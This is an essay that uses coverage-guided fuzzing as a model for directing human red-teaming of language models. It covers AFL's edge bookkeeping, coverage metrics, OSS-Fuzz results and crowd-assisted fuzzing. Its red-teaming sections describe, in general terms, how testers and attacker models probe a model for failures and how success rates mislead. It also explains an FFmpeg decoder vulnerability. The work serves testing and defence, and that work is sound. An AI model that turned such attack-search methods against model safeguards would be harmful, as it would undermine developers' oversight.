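# Coverage-guided fuzzing as a model for directing human red-teaming of language models

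## How fuzzing and red-teaming search for failures

Fuzzing is a way of testing software. A program called a fuzzer generates very large numbers of inputs, runs the software on each one, and reports those that make it fail. In AI, red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly so that its developers can understand the failure and fix it. Both have far too many possible inputs to try, so most of the skill lies in choosing the next one. Modern fuzzers use code coverage, a record of the parts of the program that the tests have reached so far, to help them choose, but red teams have no agreed equivalent.

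The earliest fuzzers tried random inputs without measuring anything. In the early 1990s, Barton Miller and colleagues ran 88 programs on random strings of characters, and over 24% of the programs crashed, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). Random strings often crash fragile programs but rarely get past the input checks in careful ones. For example, a program that opens images rejects any file that doesn't start with a few fixed bytes, so nearly every random file exercises the same short stretch of rejection code.

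### The coverage-guided loop

Coverage-guided fuzzing runs in a loop instead of guessing blindly. Before the loop can start, a person usually has to write a harness, the glue code and fixed settings that pass inputs from the fuzzer to the program. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual harness as a function that takes a string of bytes, turns it into the data structures the program expects, and calls the program's own functions on them. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives the example of libpng, a library for PNG images, whose harness loads and processes image files the fuzzer makes. If a harness never calls the code that writes images, that code stays untested however long the fuzzer runs.

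The tester normally also supplies seeds, which are sample inputs (a few valid images, say) for the fuzzer to start from. Inputs that the fuzzer later keeps are also called seeds, and the whole collection is called the corpus.

1. The compiler instruments the program, meaning that it inserts a few extra instructions wherever the code can branch.
2. The fuzzer runs the program on a seed, and the extra instructions record every edge that the run crosses. An edge is a jump from one straight-line block of code to another, and it is the usual unit of code coverage.
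3. The fuzzer mutates the seed. It might flip some bits, add a small number to a byte, delete a block, or splice in a piece of another seed.
4. It runs the program on the mutant and compares the edges with all those seen so far.
5. If the mutant crashed the program, the fuzzer saves it for the report. If the mutant crossed a new edge, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. Otherwise the mutant goes in the bin.
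6. The fuzzer picks a seed from the corpus and returns to step 3, until time runs out.

This bookkeeping has to be fast, because fuzzers often run hundreds or thousands of inputs a second, as GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* notes. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), an influential early fuzzer of this kind, does it with three lines of code, as *Technical Details* from its successor, AFL++, explains. Each block of code has a random number. When the program enters a block, the inserted code combines that number with the previous block's number and adds one to the counter at the resulting position in a 64-kilobyte table. It first shifts the previous block's number by one bit, so that jumps from A to B and from B to A are counted in different places. Two edges sometimes share a counter (about 7% do in a program with 10,000 branches), which AFL's designer accepted for the sake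 of speed. AFL also sorts the counts into coarse ranges, so it keeps an input that makes a block run twice where it had only ever run once, but not one that only takes a loop from 47 rounds to 48.

Step 5 needs an oracle, which is whatever decides that a test has exposed a failure. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists crashes, hangs and failed assertions among the failures an oracle can catch. Testers often add sanitizers, checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), by two Google staff members, puts the false-positive rate of Google's fuzzing service at near zero.

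### A program with two checks

Here is a program that crashes on exactly one input.

```
read two characters, a and b
if a is "h":
    if b is "i":
        crash
print "done"
exit
```

Suppose the seed is "me". The first check fails, the program jumps to the last two lines, and the map holds one edge. The fuzzer now changes one character at a time. It discards "my" and "mq" because they cross the same edge as "me". Eventually it produces "he", which passes the first check and fails the second. The program hasn't crashed, but "he" crosses new edges, so the fuzzer keeps it. A tester who looked only for crashes would see no difference between "he" and "my". One lucky change then turns "he" into "hi".

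The saving is easy to work out. Say that each mutation picks one of the two characters at random and replaces it with one of 256 possible values. The chance of turning "me" into "he" is 1/2 × 1/256, or 1 in 512, so that step takes 512 tries on average. Getting from "he" to "hi" takes another 512, which makes 1,024 in all. A fuzzer with no feedback, making up both characters afresh every time, needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 tries on average. (The figure of 1,024 assumes that the fuzzer drops "me" as soon as it has "he". If it splits its tries evenly between the two, the total is 1,536, which is still over forty times fewer.)

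With *n* checks on *n* characters, the expected number of tries is 256*n*² with feedback and 256 to the power *n* without it, so the gap widens very fast. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, work through the case of four checks, using a program that crashes only on the input "bad!". Blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries and feedback needs 4,096, roughly a million times fewer. The 4,096 figure is for a fuzzer that makes no more tries on each seed than it has to. A fuzzer that makes a fixed 65,536 tries on each of the four seeds, as AFL might, needs about 262,000.

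*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, actually runs essentially the same program. 30,000 mutated inputs covered two of the program's statements without feedback and four with it. The run with feedback ended one check short of the crash, with a corpus of "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", each with one more correct letter than the last.

Feedback helps only when the measurement captures partial progress. Toy programs make the method look more effective than it is, because changing a single character is enough to pass each check. If the program had compared both characters in one step, "he" would have crossed no new edge, and the fuzzer would have had to guess both characters at once.

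Coverage feedback often helps a fuzzer reach more code in real programs. AFL's notes describe a test on GNU patch, a tool that applies edits to text files, starting from a dummy text file that crossed 163 edges. Blind mutation reached 265 edges over a comparable number of runs. Keeping every input that crossed a new edge raised the total to 2,070, and also counting how often each edge was crossed raised it to 2,597. By then the fuzzer had assembled a four-part edit file in one of the formats that patch reads, while blind mutation had produced only the first four bytes of one. The gap between blind and guided mutation was much smaller, at 1,409 edges against 2,040, in a second test that started from a valid edit file and used only simple sequential mutations. A valid file already contains some of the structure that the fuzzer would otherwise have to find. These results come from single sessions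 on one program, in notes that the AFL++ project labels outdated, so the exact ratios are not reliable, but an eight- to tenfold difference is unlikely to be luck.

Some earlier fuzzers kept one best input and tried to improve it. According to the same notes, this approach did no better than blind mutation in AFL's tests, whereas a growing corpus let the fuzzer develop inputs in several incompatible directions at once.

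A fuzzer that keeps a corpus also has to choose which saved input, or seed, to mutate next. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in compiled programs, and counted how many inputs had followed each path through it. They found that 30% of the paths had received only one input each, while another 10% had received between 1,000 and 100,000 each. Most of the inputs repeated paths that had already been tested, often through the code that rejects invalid files. Their modified fuzzer, AFLFast, gives more tries to seeds whose paths few inputs have followed. It exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed in eight runs of 24 hours each. A coverage record can therefore be used to find what has been tested too much as well as to spot what is new.

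### The scale of fuzzing today

Much widely used open-source software now goes through this loop every day. OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016, was fuzzing 1,320 projects as of August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?*, and by default it builds each one daily. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) reports that more than 99% of OSS-Fuzz projects use libFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer, alone or alongside others.

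*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.12 million sessions from 878 of these projects and describes the pipeline. Developers upload their build settings and harnesses. The service compiles the current code, spreads the fuzzing over many machines, and files a report when something crashes. That report stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug. The service also publishes a daily coverage report. One for the networking software Avahi shows that the fuzzers had reached 2,335 of 3,046 lines, or 76.66%.

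Language models now search for software bugs alongside fuzzers. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. From April to September 2026, a fuzzer called Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities that led to fixes, and BigSleep, a language-model agent that reviews new code, found 45. Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped, though dedicated experiments suggested that roughly 60% could have been found by both. Groß recommends running both systems.

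### Red-teaming a language model

A red team tests a language model by sending it prompts and examining the text it returns. In manual red-teaming, people write the prompts. These testers may be the developer's own staff, outside contractors, members of the public, or specialists hired for one subject, such as biologists or fraud investigators. A tester usually starts with a goal, such as getting the model to reveal private data, then tries an approach, reads the reply and adjusts. Failed attempts are informative, because a hesitant or partial refusal suggests that a variation on the same approach might work. A good tester uses judgment to do roughly what the fuzzer does when it keeps "he".

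Automated red-teaming uses software to write prompts. Often a second language model acts as the attacker. It produces prompts in bulk, receives the replies or a score for each, and rewrites the promising ones. Simpler tools fill in templates or vary known prompts. Both approaches produce far more prompts than people can write, but an attacker model rewarded only for success tends to settle on a trick that works and repeat it with small changes.

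A red team also has to judge the model's replies, which is harder than recognizing a crash. Whether a reply is harmful can depend on how specific it is, whether it is correct, and what the person asking could do with it. Human judges work from written guidelines and still disagree about borderline cases. Large campaigns mostly rely on a trained classifier or another language model, with people checking a sample. The judge, human or automated, is the oracle, and its mistakes affect the results. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, and the judge catches every real failure but also flags 4% of the harmless replies, the measured failure rate will be about 5%, and most of the flagged replies will be false alarms.

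That measured rate is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour. If 50 of 1,000 prompts produce it, the rate is 5%. The rate works well enough for narrow jobs, such as rerunning the same prompts with the same judge to see whether a fix has helped. It is less reliable for comparing results from different tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or on measurements of low validity. Suppose an attack on a particular model succeeds one time in twenty. A team that tries each prompt once will report 5%, while a team that tries each prompt ten times and counts any success will report about 40%, if the attempts are independent.

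Even a carefully measured attack success rate doesn't show how many different approaches the testers tried. One team might write 1,000 variations on a single role-playing trick and succeed with 300, while another spreads 1,000 prompts over fifty approaches and succeeds with 50 prompts across twelve of them. The first team would report the higher rate, 30% against 5%, but would have found one weakness to the second team's twelve. The omission matters most when the rate is low, because zero successes in 1,000 prompts could mean that the model is robust or that every prompt was a version of the same bad idea. Avahi's developers can see in their coverage report which 711 lines no test has reached, but a red team's success rate doesn't come with a list of what the team has not tried.

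Expert attention is the scarce resource in both software security and red-teaming. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Red-teaming also depends on specialists with limited hours, and any time they spend repeating an approach that colleagues have already exhausted is wasted. Fuzzing researchers have learned to use coverage to show experts where a stuck fuzzer needs their help. A language model has no fixed list of edges to cover, so can a red team keep a good enough record of what it has tried to decide where its experts should go next?

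## What code coverage tells a tester and what it misses

Testers measure coverage because a test cannot expose a bug in code it never runs. Coverage matters most when a fuzzer finds nothing. A month without a crash could mean that the program is sound, or that the fuzzer never got past the code that rejects invalid files. A fuzzer that didn't work at all would find no bugs either, as Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman point out in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022). The lack of crashes is some evidence that the program is sound if the fuzzer covered 95% of the code, but almost no evidence if it covered 5%.

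Fioraldi, D’Elia and Balzarotti, in *The Use of Likely Invariants as Feedback for Fuzzers*, call coverage "a necessary but not sufficient condition to discover bugs". A bug appears only when the program reaches the faulty instruction with variable values that make the instruction fail. The small program that crashed on "hi" was unusually easy to test because reaching the last line was enough to trigger the crash. Bugs like that are rare outside artificial test sets.

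The argument also applies only to finding bugs by running the code. A person or a language model can find a bug in a line that no test has run by reading the source code.

### Code that the fuzzer never reached

GitHub describes several projects in which serious bugs survived years of daily fuzzing. One is GStreamer, the multimedia framework that Ubuntu uses to open video files. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. The public statistics largely explain this. GStreamer had two active harnesses and coverage of about 19%, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses and the compression library bzip2 had coverage of 93%. GitHub doesn't list which of the 29 bugs were in code that fuzzing hadn't reached, but most of them probably were, since that code made up about four-fifths of the project.

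Anyone who looked at the coverage figure on the page could have seen that GStreamer needed more harnesses, but nobody had written them. GitHub attributes this to a false sense of security, in which developers enrol a project, assume it is protected and forget about it. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so they aren't fuzzed at all.

Poppler, a library for reading PDF files, seemed much better tested, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. Then a second GitHub researcher published an attack on Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, in which the victim only had to open a malicious file. The flaw was in DjVuLibre, a library for the DjVu document format. Evince came with DjVuLibre by default, but the OSS-Fuzz build left it out, so the coverage figure didn't include its code. Other libraries that Poppler relies on were apparently in the build but lacked the instructions that record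 edges, so the fuzzer would discard an input that reached new code only inside them.

A coverage percentage depends on which code is counted in the total. Suppose tests reach 6,000 of a program's 10,000 lines, and the program also uses a library of another 10,000 lines that nobody measures or tests. The report will show 60%, but the tests have reached only 30% of the code that users run. A red team that reported testing 60% of its listed risks would overstate its coverage in the same way if the list omitted a risk.

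Coverage percentages can also fall because the program grows. Shirai and colleagues looked at 2,247 coverage reports for the encryption library Mbed TLS and found that its coverage fell almost continuously. The fuzzers were running about as many lines as before, but the developers kept adding code.

Some gaps in coverage come from people's choices about what to test. Outside researchers were still reporting vulnerabilities in Exiv2, a library that reads and writes photo metadata, after it had spent more than three years in OSS-Fuzz. According to GitHub, people who fuzz media formats concentrate on the code that reads files, which is the obvious target, and neglect the code that writes them. GitHub advises getting coverage above 90% before trying more sophisticated techniques, if necessary by simulating failures such as full memory or a dropped connection. The 90% threshold is based on one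 researcher's experience rather than an experiment.

### Code that ran without failing

Even 100% coverage would leave bugs behind. GitHub gives the example of a function in a simple web server. The function ran 1,910 times under fuzzing without a problem, but it divides by 4,312 minus a padding length set by whoever sends the request. A padding length of exactly 4,312 makes the server divide by zero and crash, even though the line looks thoroughly tested on a coverage report. If the fuzzer had picked 1,910 padding lengths at random from the full range of a 32-bit number, its chance of finding the bug would have been about 1 in 2.2 million.

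A real case came to light in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe bugs that a new Anthropic language model had found in widely used software. One was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on and that researchers have written whole papers about fuzzing. The bug is in its decoder for the H.264 video format, and it works like this:

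1. An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices. Each slice is a run of macroblocks, which are squares of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. When the decoder smooths the edge of a macroblock, it sometimes needs pixels from the macroblock next door, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table with the slice number for every position in the frame.
3. Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so the largest number it can hold is 65,535. The decoder starts by filling the whole table with 65,535, to mean "no slice here yet". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit.
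4. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so the two never clash. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. The decoder compares that number with the filler value beyond the edge of the frame, finds that they match, and treats a neighbour that doesn't exist as real. It then writes outside its own memory and crashes.

The choice of filler value dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes and would be hard to turn into a working attack. It is still a good example of what coverage misses. The code doesn't check the slice counter against a limit, so no branch separates a frame with 300 slices from one with 60,000. AFL's edge counts don't help much, since each is a single byte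 that wraps round to zero after 255. A fuzzer that happened to add slices would get no steady signal that it was getting closer to the bug.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the bug had escaped detection in 5 million previous automated tests. The number comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page that announced the model's release to selected partners, but that page says automated tools had "hit" the line of code five million times. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted, and the FFmpeg passage in the technical account doesn't include the figure.

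One test can run a line thousands of times, so the number of hits is not the number of tests. A video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs 8,160 macroblocks, so a line that runs once per macroblock would reach five million hits in about 613 frames, or some twenty seconds of video. It isn't clear from either page whether this line does run once per macroblock. People have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that the hits presumably came from far more tests than that would require. But the count doesn't measure how much the hits differed from one another, and none of them differed in the way needed to expose the bug.

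Fuzzers can't reach some conditions in practice because the inputs would be too large or take too long to run. AFL caps inputs at 1 megabyte, so a frame with 65,536 slices has an average of 16 bytes for each. GitHub mentions a bug in libxml2, a library for reading XML documents, that needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes. It also mentions a bug in Poppler that appears only after a counter has gone up about 4.3 billion times. A demonstration of the Poppler bug took 12 hours to run, while fuzzers typically allow each input 1 to 10 milliseconds.

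### Finer records of what ran

If edges are too coarse, the obvious remedy is to record more. We can see the main options in a program that moves a robot east or north across a grid, one step per letter of input, and after each step prints the strength of the signal from a beacon at (30, 2).

```
x = 0, y = 0
for each letter in the input:
    if the letter is "E":
        x = x + 1
        signal()
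    if the letter is "N":
        y = y + 1
        signal()

function signal():
    print 100 / (distance from (x, y) to (30, 2))
```

If the robot lands on the beacon, the distance is zero and the program crashes. A long random string of E's and N's will do this about once in 8.7 million tries.

**Edge coverage** records the jumps between blocks of code. The input "EN" crosses every edge in the program, so after two letters coverage is complete and the fuzzer has nothing left to aim for. (AFL's counts of how often each edge ran would help the robot along for a while, but the ranges get coarser as the counts rise.)

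**Context-sensitive coverage** also records what ran just before. AFL++ offers two versions, one that records the chain of function calls leading to an edge and one that records the last few blocks. If it recorded the robot's previous move, "NE" would count as new after "EN", even though both cross the same edges.

**Value coverage** records the values that chosen variables have taken. Each time *x* reaches a new high, the fuzzer keeps the input and can build on it to move further east. But value coverage tracks *x* and *y* separately.

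**State coverage** records the contents of the program's memory taken together, which here means the pair (*x*, *y*).

The table shows which inputs a fuzzer would keep under each measure. In the last column, the robot has already been to *x* = 29 and to *y* = 2, but never both at once, and has made every possible pair of moves.

| Coverage | "NE" after "EN" | "EEN" after "EN" | First visit to (29, 2) |
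|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Context-sensitive | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| Value | Discard | Keep | Discard |
| State | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Only state coverage rewards the robot for standing one step from the beacon. Context-sensitive coverage records more detail than edge coverage, but the extra detail doesn't help here, because the robot ends up in the same place whichever order it moves in. In other programs, order matters. GitHub's example is a chain of plugins that all change the same shared variables. Running them in a different order can leave the program in a very different state without crossing any new edges.

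### The cost of recording too much

The grid has no boundary, which is a problem for state coverage even though it otherwise looks like the best measure. A fuzzer rewarded for every new position can send the robot north forever, and each step will count as progress. If the program also stored the time of day, every run would produce a new state, even one that repeated an earlier path exactly. Real programs have far more variables than the robot, and just ten 32-bit numbers have more than 10^96 possible combinations.

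A fuzzer divides its time among the inputs it keeps, so each new one leaves less time for the others. Fioraldi and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and colleagues on fuzzers that kept an input whenever it moved a new value into or out of memory. In two versions, the corpus of saved inputs grew to 21 and 14 times its normal size on average, and to 512 times in the worst case. Most of these inputs differed so little that they were very unlikely to lead to new bugs. Measures based on the order of execution were worthwhile, although they made the corpus about eight times larger. Fioraldi and colleagues conclude that rewarding every new state often leads a fuzzer to find fewer bugs.

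To limit the number of values to track, GitHub suggests dividing a variable's range into buckets and counting each bucket once. The original problem remains in a milder form, since a thousand equal buckets for a 32-bit number would hold about 4.3 million values each, and only one value crashes the web server. The buckets can be narrower where bugs are likely, but someone has to know where that is. GitHub leaves the choice of variables to the experience of developers and researchers. Likewise, Fioraldi and colleagues judged that the most successful approximation of state coverage at the time relied on a human expert to mark the parts of the program where the state mattered.

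Their own method finds the groups automatically. It starts with an ordinary 24-hour coverage-guided run, then looks for rules that the program's variables followed throughout. In libsndfile, a library for audio files, it found two such rules in the code that prepares to decode a type of WAV file. The block size was always 0, 2 or 256, and it was always smaller than the number of samples per block. Both rules reflect only the inputs the fuzzer had happened to try, not the program's design.

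Each of the two rules can hold or fail, so the possible states fall into four groups, and the first run had visited only one of them. In the second run, the fuzzer treated an edge as new if the program crossed it while breaking a new combination of rules. An input that broke one rule was therefore worth keeping, just as "he" was worth keeping on the way to "hi", and the fuzzer could combine it with another input that broke the other rule. It found a real vulnerability this way, one that needed both rules to fail at once (for instance, a block size of 1,280 with 8 samples per block). Every coverage-guided fuzzer in the experiment had reached the faulty line without triggering the bug. OSS-Fuzz, which was testing the library daily, had presumably done the same.

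Fioraldi and colleagues compared this fuzzer with standard AFL++ on eight programs, in five runs of 48 hours each. Its corpus was only 62% larger, and the two fuzzers covered almost exactly the same number of edges. Yet the new fuzzer found 147 bugs and AFL++ found 94, where each total is the sum of the medians for the eight programs. AFL++ had reached the faulty instruction for 43 of 65 bugs it missed.

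This result shows directly that equal coverage doesn't mean equal testing, but it comes mostly from one program. PCRE2, a library for matching patterns in text, accounts for 42 of the 53 extra bugs and for 41 of the 43 that the standard fuzzer reached without triggering. It relies on lookup tables, so its behavior depends unusually heavily on data. The two fuzzers found the same number of bugs in two of the eight programs.

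More detailed coverage didn't always help. Adding context-sensitive coverage raised the standard fuzzer's total from 94 to 104 but lowered the rule-based fuzzer's from 147 to 138. The researchers attributed the drop to the larger corpus, which left more to chance in which inputs the fuzzer reached within 48 hours.

A fuzzer that ignores state can also waste time. Hazimeh (2024), in *To Infinity, and Beyond (Coverage)*, studied programs whose response depends on what has happened before, such as language parsers and video games. He estimates that fuzzers guided only by code coverage could spend upwards of 80% of their time on such programs duplicating their own work. For example, if a fuzzer has saved both "EN" and "NE", which both put the robot at (1, 1), it will try everything it tries after one input again after the other. The 80% is an estimate of what could happen on programs with complicated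 states, not the normal rate of waste.

These findings are consistent if the aim is to separate states that could lead to different failures and merge the rest. Fuzzing researchers have a workable default unit in the edge, which the compiler supplies automatically, but red teams have to invent their own units. A team that marks "fraud" as covered after one prompt will miss nearly everything in that category, while one that counts every new wording as progress will reward its testers for paraphrasing. Neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that a set of tests activates above a threshold, involves a similar choice about what counts as different.

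### How well coverage predicts bugs

Opinions on whether code coverage is a good measure of a fuzzer have shifted several times. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, an influential 2018 review, found that nearly half of the papers it examined measured coverage. It argued that there was no fundamental reason for higher coverage to mean more bugs, and that coverage should come second to a count of bugs actually found. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) measured how closely line coverage tracked the number of distinct bugs, on a scale where 1 means that the two always rise together and 0 means no relation. Most of the results were below 0.60.

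Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ran a much larger test in 2022, with ten fuzzers on 24 programs and twenty 23-hour runs for each combination. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs. On the same scale, the correlation between coverage and bugs found was 0.91 on average. But when the researchers ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and again by bugs, the two rankings agreed only moderately, at about 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the one with higher coverage typically found fewer bugs on 10% to 20% of the programs.

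The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. The 0.91 comes from measurements taken throughout each run. Total coverage and total bugs found can only rise during a run, so a high score is unsurprising. It supports the modest claim that a fuzzer still reaching new code is probably still finding bugs. The 0.50 concerns choosing among several fuzzers, for which coverage is a much weaker guide.

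The same experiment shows why a fuzzer is worth running after its coverage has levelled off. In the first 15 minutes, the fuzzer reached most of the branches it would ever reach. After that, its coverage rose only slightly, but it found many more bugs. Böhme and colleagues cite an older study of random testing in which more than half of the bugs turned up in the last two-thirds of the run, while coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

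*In Bugs We Trust?*, a July 2026 follow-up by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, attributed part of the poor agreement to the bug counts. They split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, compared the rankings, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. With the 2022 data, rankings by coverage agreed well between halves (0.84), while rankings by bugs agreed only weakly (0.37). The coverage ranking on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better (0.63) than the bug ranking on the first half did.

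Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's ranking can depend on which few programs happen to suit it. Coverage lost its advantage on Magma, a set of programs in which researchers have planted more than a hundred known bugs. There, coverage predicted the bug ranking at 0.61 and bugs predicted it at 0.60. So coverage is a better measure than the 2022 result suggested, at least when real bugs are scarce and there are several programs to average over. But a well-covered function in any one program may still be unsafe. Red teams that compare methods by counting a handful of rare failures are likely to see similar noise.

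Evidence from everyday use is less clear. In their analysis of OSS-Fuzz sessions, Shirai and colleagues matched 5,465 bug reports to coverage measurements from the same version of the code. Coverage rose in 51.6% of the sessions that found a bug and 20.6% of those that didn't, as one would expect if new code reveals new bugs. But coverage also fell more often in the sessions that found a bug (27.9% against 18.4%).

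When coverage fell, it was probably because developers had just made large changes. New code lowers the coverage percentage until the fuzzer reaches it, and new code also tends to contain bugs. Large changes could also explain some of the rises, so the figures don't show that an extra point of coverage will produce a given number of bugs. In the remaining 20.5% of bug-finding sessions, coverage didn't change.

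Fuzzing also keeps finding bugs for a long time. It found a bug in about 36% of projects in their first session and 20% in their second. The rate dropped below 5% by the 26th session, then settled at around 2% and drifted down slightly over thousands of sessions.

All of these comparisons assume that someone notices when the program fails. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that coverage can't measure this. A C program that reads one byte too many will probably keep running without a visible error. With a sanitizer, the same input produces a bug report, but the coverage is identical. Similarly, a thousand red-team prompts on a subject would count as coverage of that subject even if the judge had misread every harmful reply.

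## How people help a fuzzer that has stopped making progress

Most fuzzing runs reach a lot of code early and then find less and less. The stage when almost nothing new turns up is called a coverage plateau. *Homo in Machina* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) reports that it usually comes within 24 hours, and much of the program may still be untouched. A tester can then run the fuzzer on more machines or ask a person to work out what is blocking it.

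### What more computing power buys

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the first option by running AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, but each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed by a roughly constant factor. If that factor is two, finding five more bugs takes 32 times as many machines, and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many. The number of machines needed to cover new code grew at least as fast. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

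Böhme and Falk simulated 64 machines by rescaling the clock on existing runs, so that six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. They therefore assumed that more machines find the same bugs faster, but their result about new bugs is a finding, since it depends on when the discoveries came. Real machines would also lose some time sharing their results, so the number of machines needed is probably higher than they estimated.

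A simple probability model explains the pattern. Let *p* be the chance that one random input reaches a particular branch. The chance that all *n* inputs miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding this up over every branch gives the number of branches a tester should expect to have covered:

expected coverage after *n* inputs = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has one branch that a random input reaches one time in 10, another that it reaches one time in 100, a third one time in 1,000, and so on. After 1,000 inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly reached the first two branches and has a 63% chance of having reached the third. It needs 10,000 inputs for the same chance of reaching the fourth and 100,000 for the fifth. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one takes longer.

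The model describes a fuzzer without feedback, for which *p* never changes, but coverage feedback can change *p* a great deal. In the program that crashed on "hi", saving "he" raised the chance of a crash on the next try from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 512. A single good seed can therefore end a plateau. Something like this may explain why coverage of libxml2, the XML library, suddenly rose partway through Böhme and Falk's runs. A person can produce the same effect deliberately by supplying the right seed.

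For some branches, *p* is exactly zero, so adding machines will not help. In an example from Bundt and colleagues, the harness for libxml2 always passed the library an empty set of options. The fuzzer therefore could not reach any code that needs an option switched on, whatever XML it produced.

In *InsightQL*, Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2025) call the conditions that block a fuzzer's progress "fuzz blockers". Some depend on the input, such as a check that only one exact number can pass, or code in a graph library that runs only on enormous graphs. Others are unrelated to the input and usually arise because the harness never calls a function or always calls it with the same settings. In earlier work with other colleagues, two of the researchers examined the main blockers in three popular libraries by hand. Most were of this second kind, which no input can get past, so someone has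 to edit the harness.

### Supplying inputs

The most direct way to help is to use the program and let the fuzzer build on the result. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues (2017) tested whether people with no security training could do this. They adapted an automatic bug-finding system that they had built for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The new version, HaCRS, sent small tasks to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. The 183 workers completed 802 tasks on 85 programs, for a total of about $1,100.

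Each task was to make a program do something that no earlier input had made it do. The workers knew nothing about edges or branches, so the interface avoided those ideas. A mock-up of the screen, for a game of rock-paper-scissors, contains:

- a short description of the program and of the task
- records of earlier sessions, with the player's input and the program's output in different colors
- a terminal in which to play
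- suggested words to type, such as "LIZARD" and "SPOCK", which the system had extracted from the program's code
- a score for reaching new code, with a minimum to aim for
- bonus goals, such as making the program print "INVALID" or "YOU WIN!!!".

The system found bonus goals by searching each program for messages that it could print but hadn't yet printed, and showed workers the list. Almost anyone can try to make a game print "YOU WIN!!!", even though an unreached block of code means nothing to most people. Workers also earned two cents for each extra percentage point of edges they reached. With the suggestions and other aids, they produced about twice as many useful inputs for programs whose purpose was easy to grasp, and nearly three times as many for the rest.

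The fuzzer mutated what the workers typed, and the system showed later workers examples of what the fuzzer had found, converting them into readable text where it could.

The researchers compared several combinations of people and software, running each for eight hours. One of the tools was symbolic execution, which works out the conditions an input must satisfy to make the program take a different branch, then solves them like equations.

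| What ran | Median coverage | Programs crashed, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 47% | 0 |
| Fuzzer alone | 43% | 28 |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 45% | 36 |
| Fuzzer and people | 52% | 48 |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 53% | 56 |

Adding people raised the number of crashed programs by 20, whether or not the fuzzer already had symbolic execution. Even if the whole $1,100 had gone on the final comparison, that would be $55 for each extra program. (The last row also includes help from five computing professionals, whose time isn't in the bill.)

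The first two rows show that the non-experts alone covered more of the typical program than the fuzzer did, yet didn't crash any of the programs. People tend to use a program as its designer intended, which takes them through many of its features but seldom into the odd combinations that break it. A fuzzer is good at odd combinations but often can't get far enough into the program to try them.

A tic-tac-toe program shows how the workers and the fuzzer complement each other. It crashes if someone finishes a round and then types "START OVER". Neither the fuzzer nor symbolic execution ever won a round, because they couldn't produce enough valid moves in a row. The workers won quickly, but then typed "PLAY AGAIN", which is harmless. The fuzzer took one of their winning games, swapped in "START OVER", and crashed the program.

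This result matters for red-teaming because it separates finding an approach that gets somewhere new from trying hundreds of variations on it, two jobs that a human tester normally does together. The workers were worth paying for the first job even though they achieved nothing alone. A red team that credits testers only with the failures they produce themselves would have given all 183 workers no credit.

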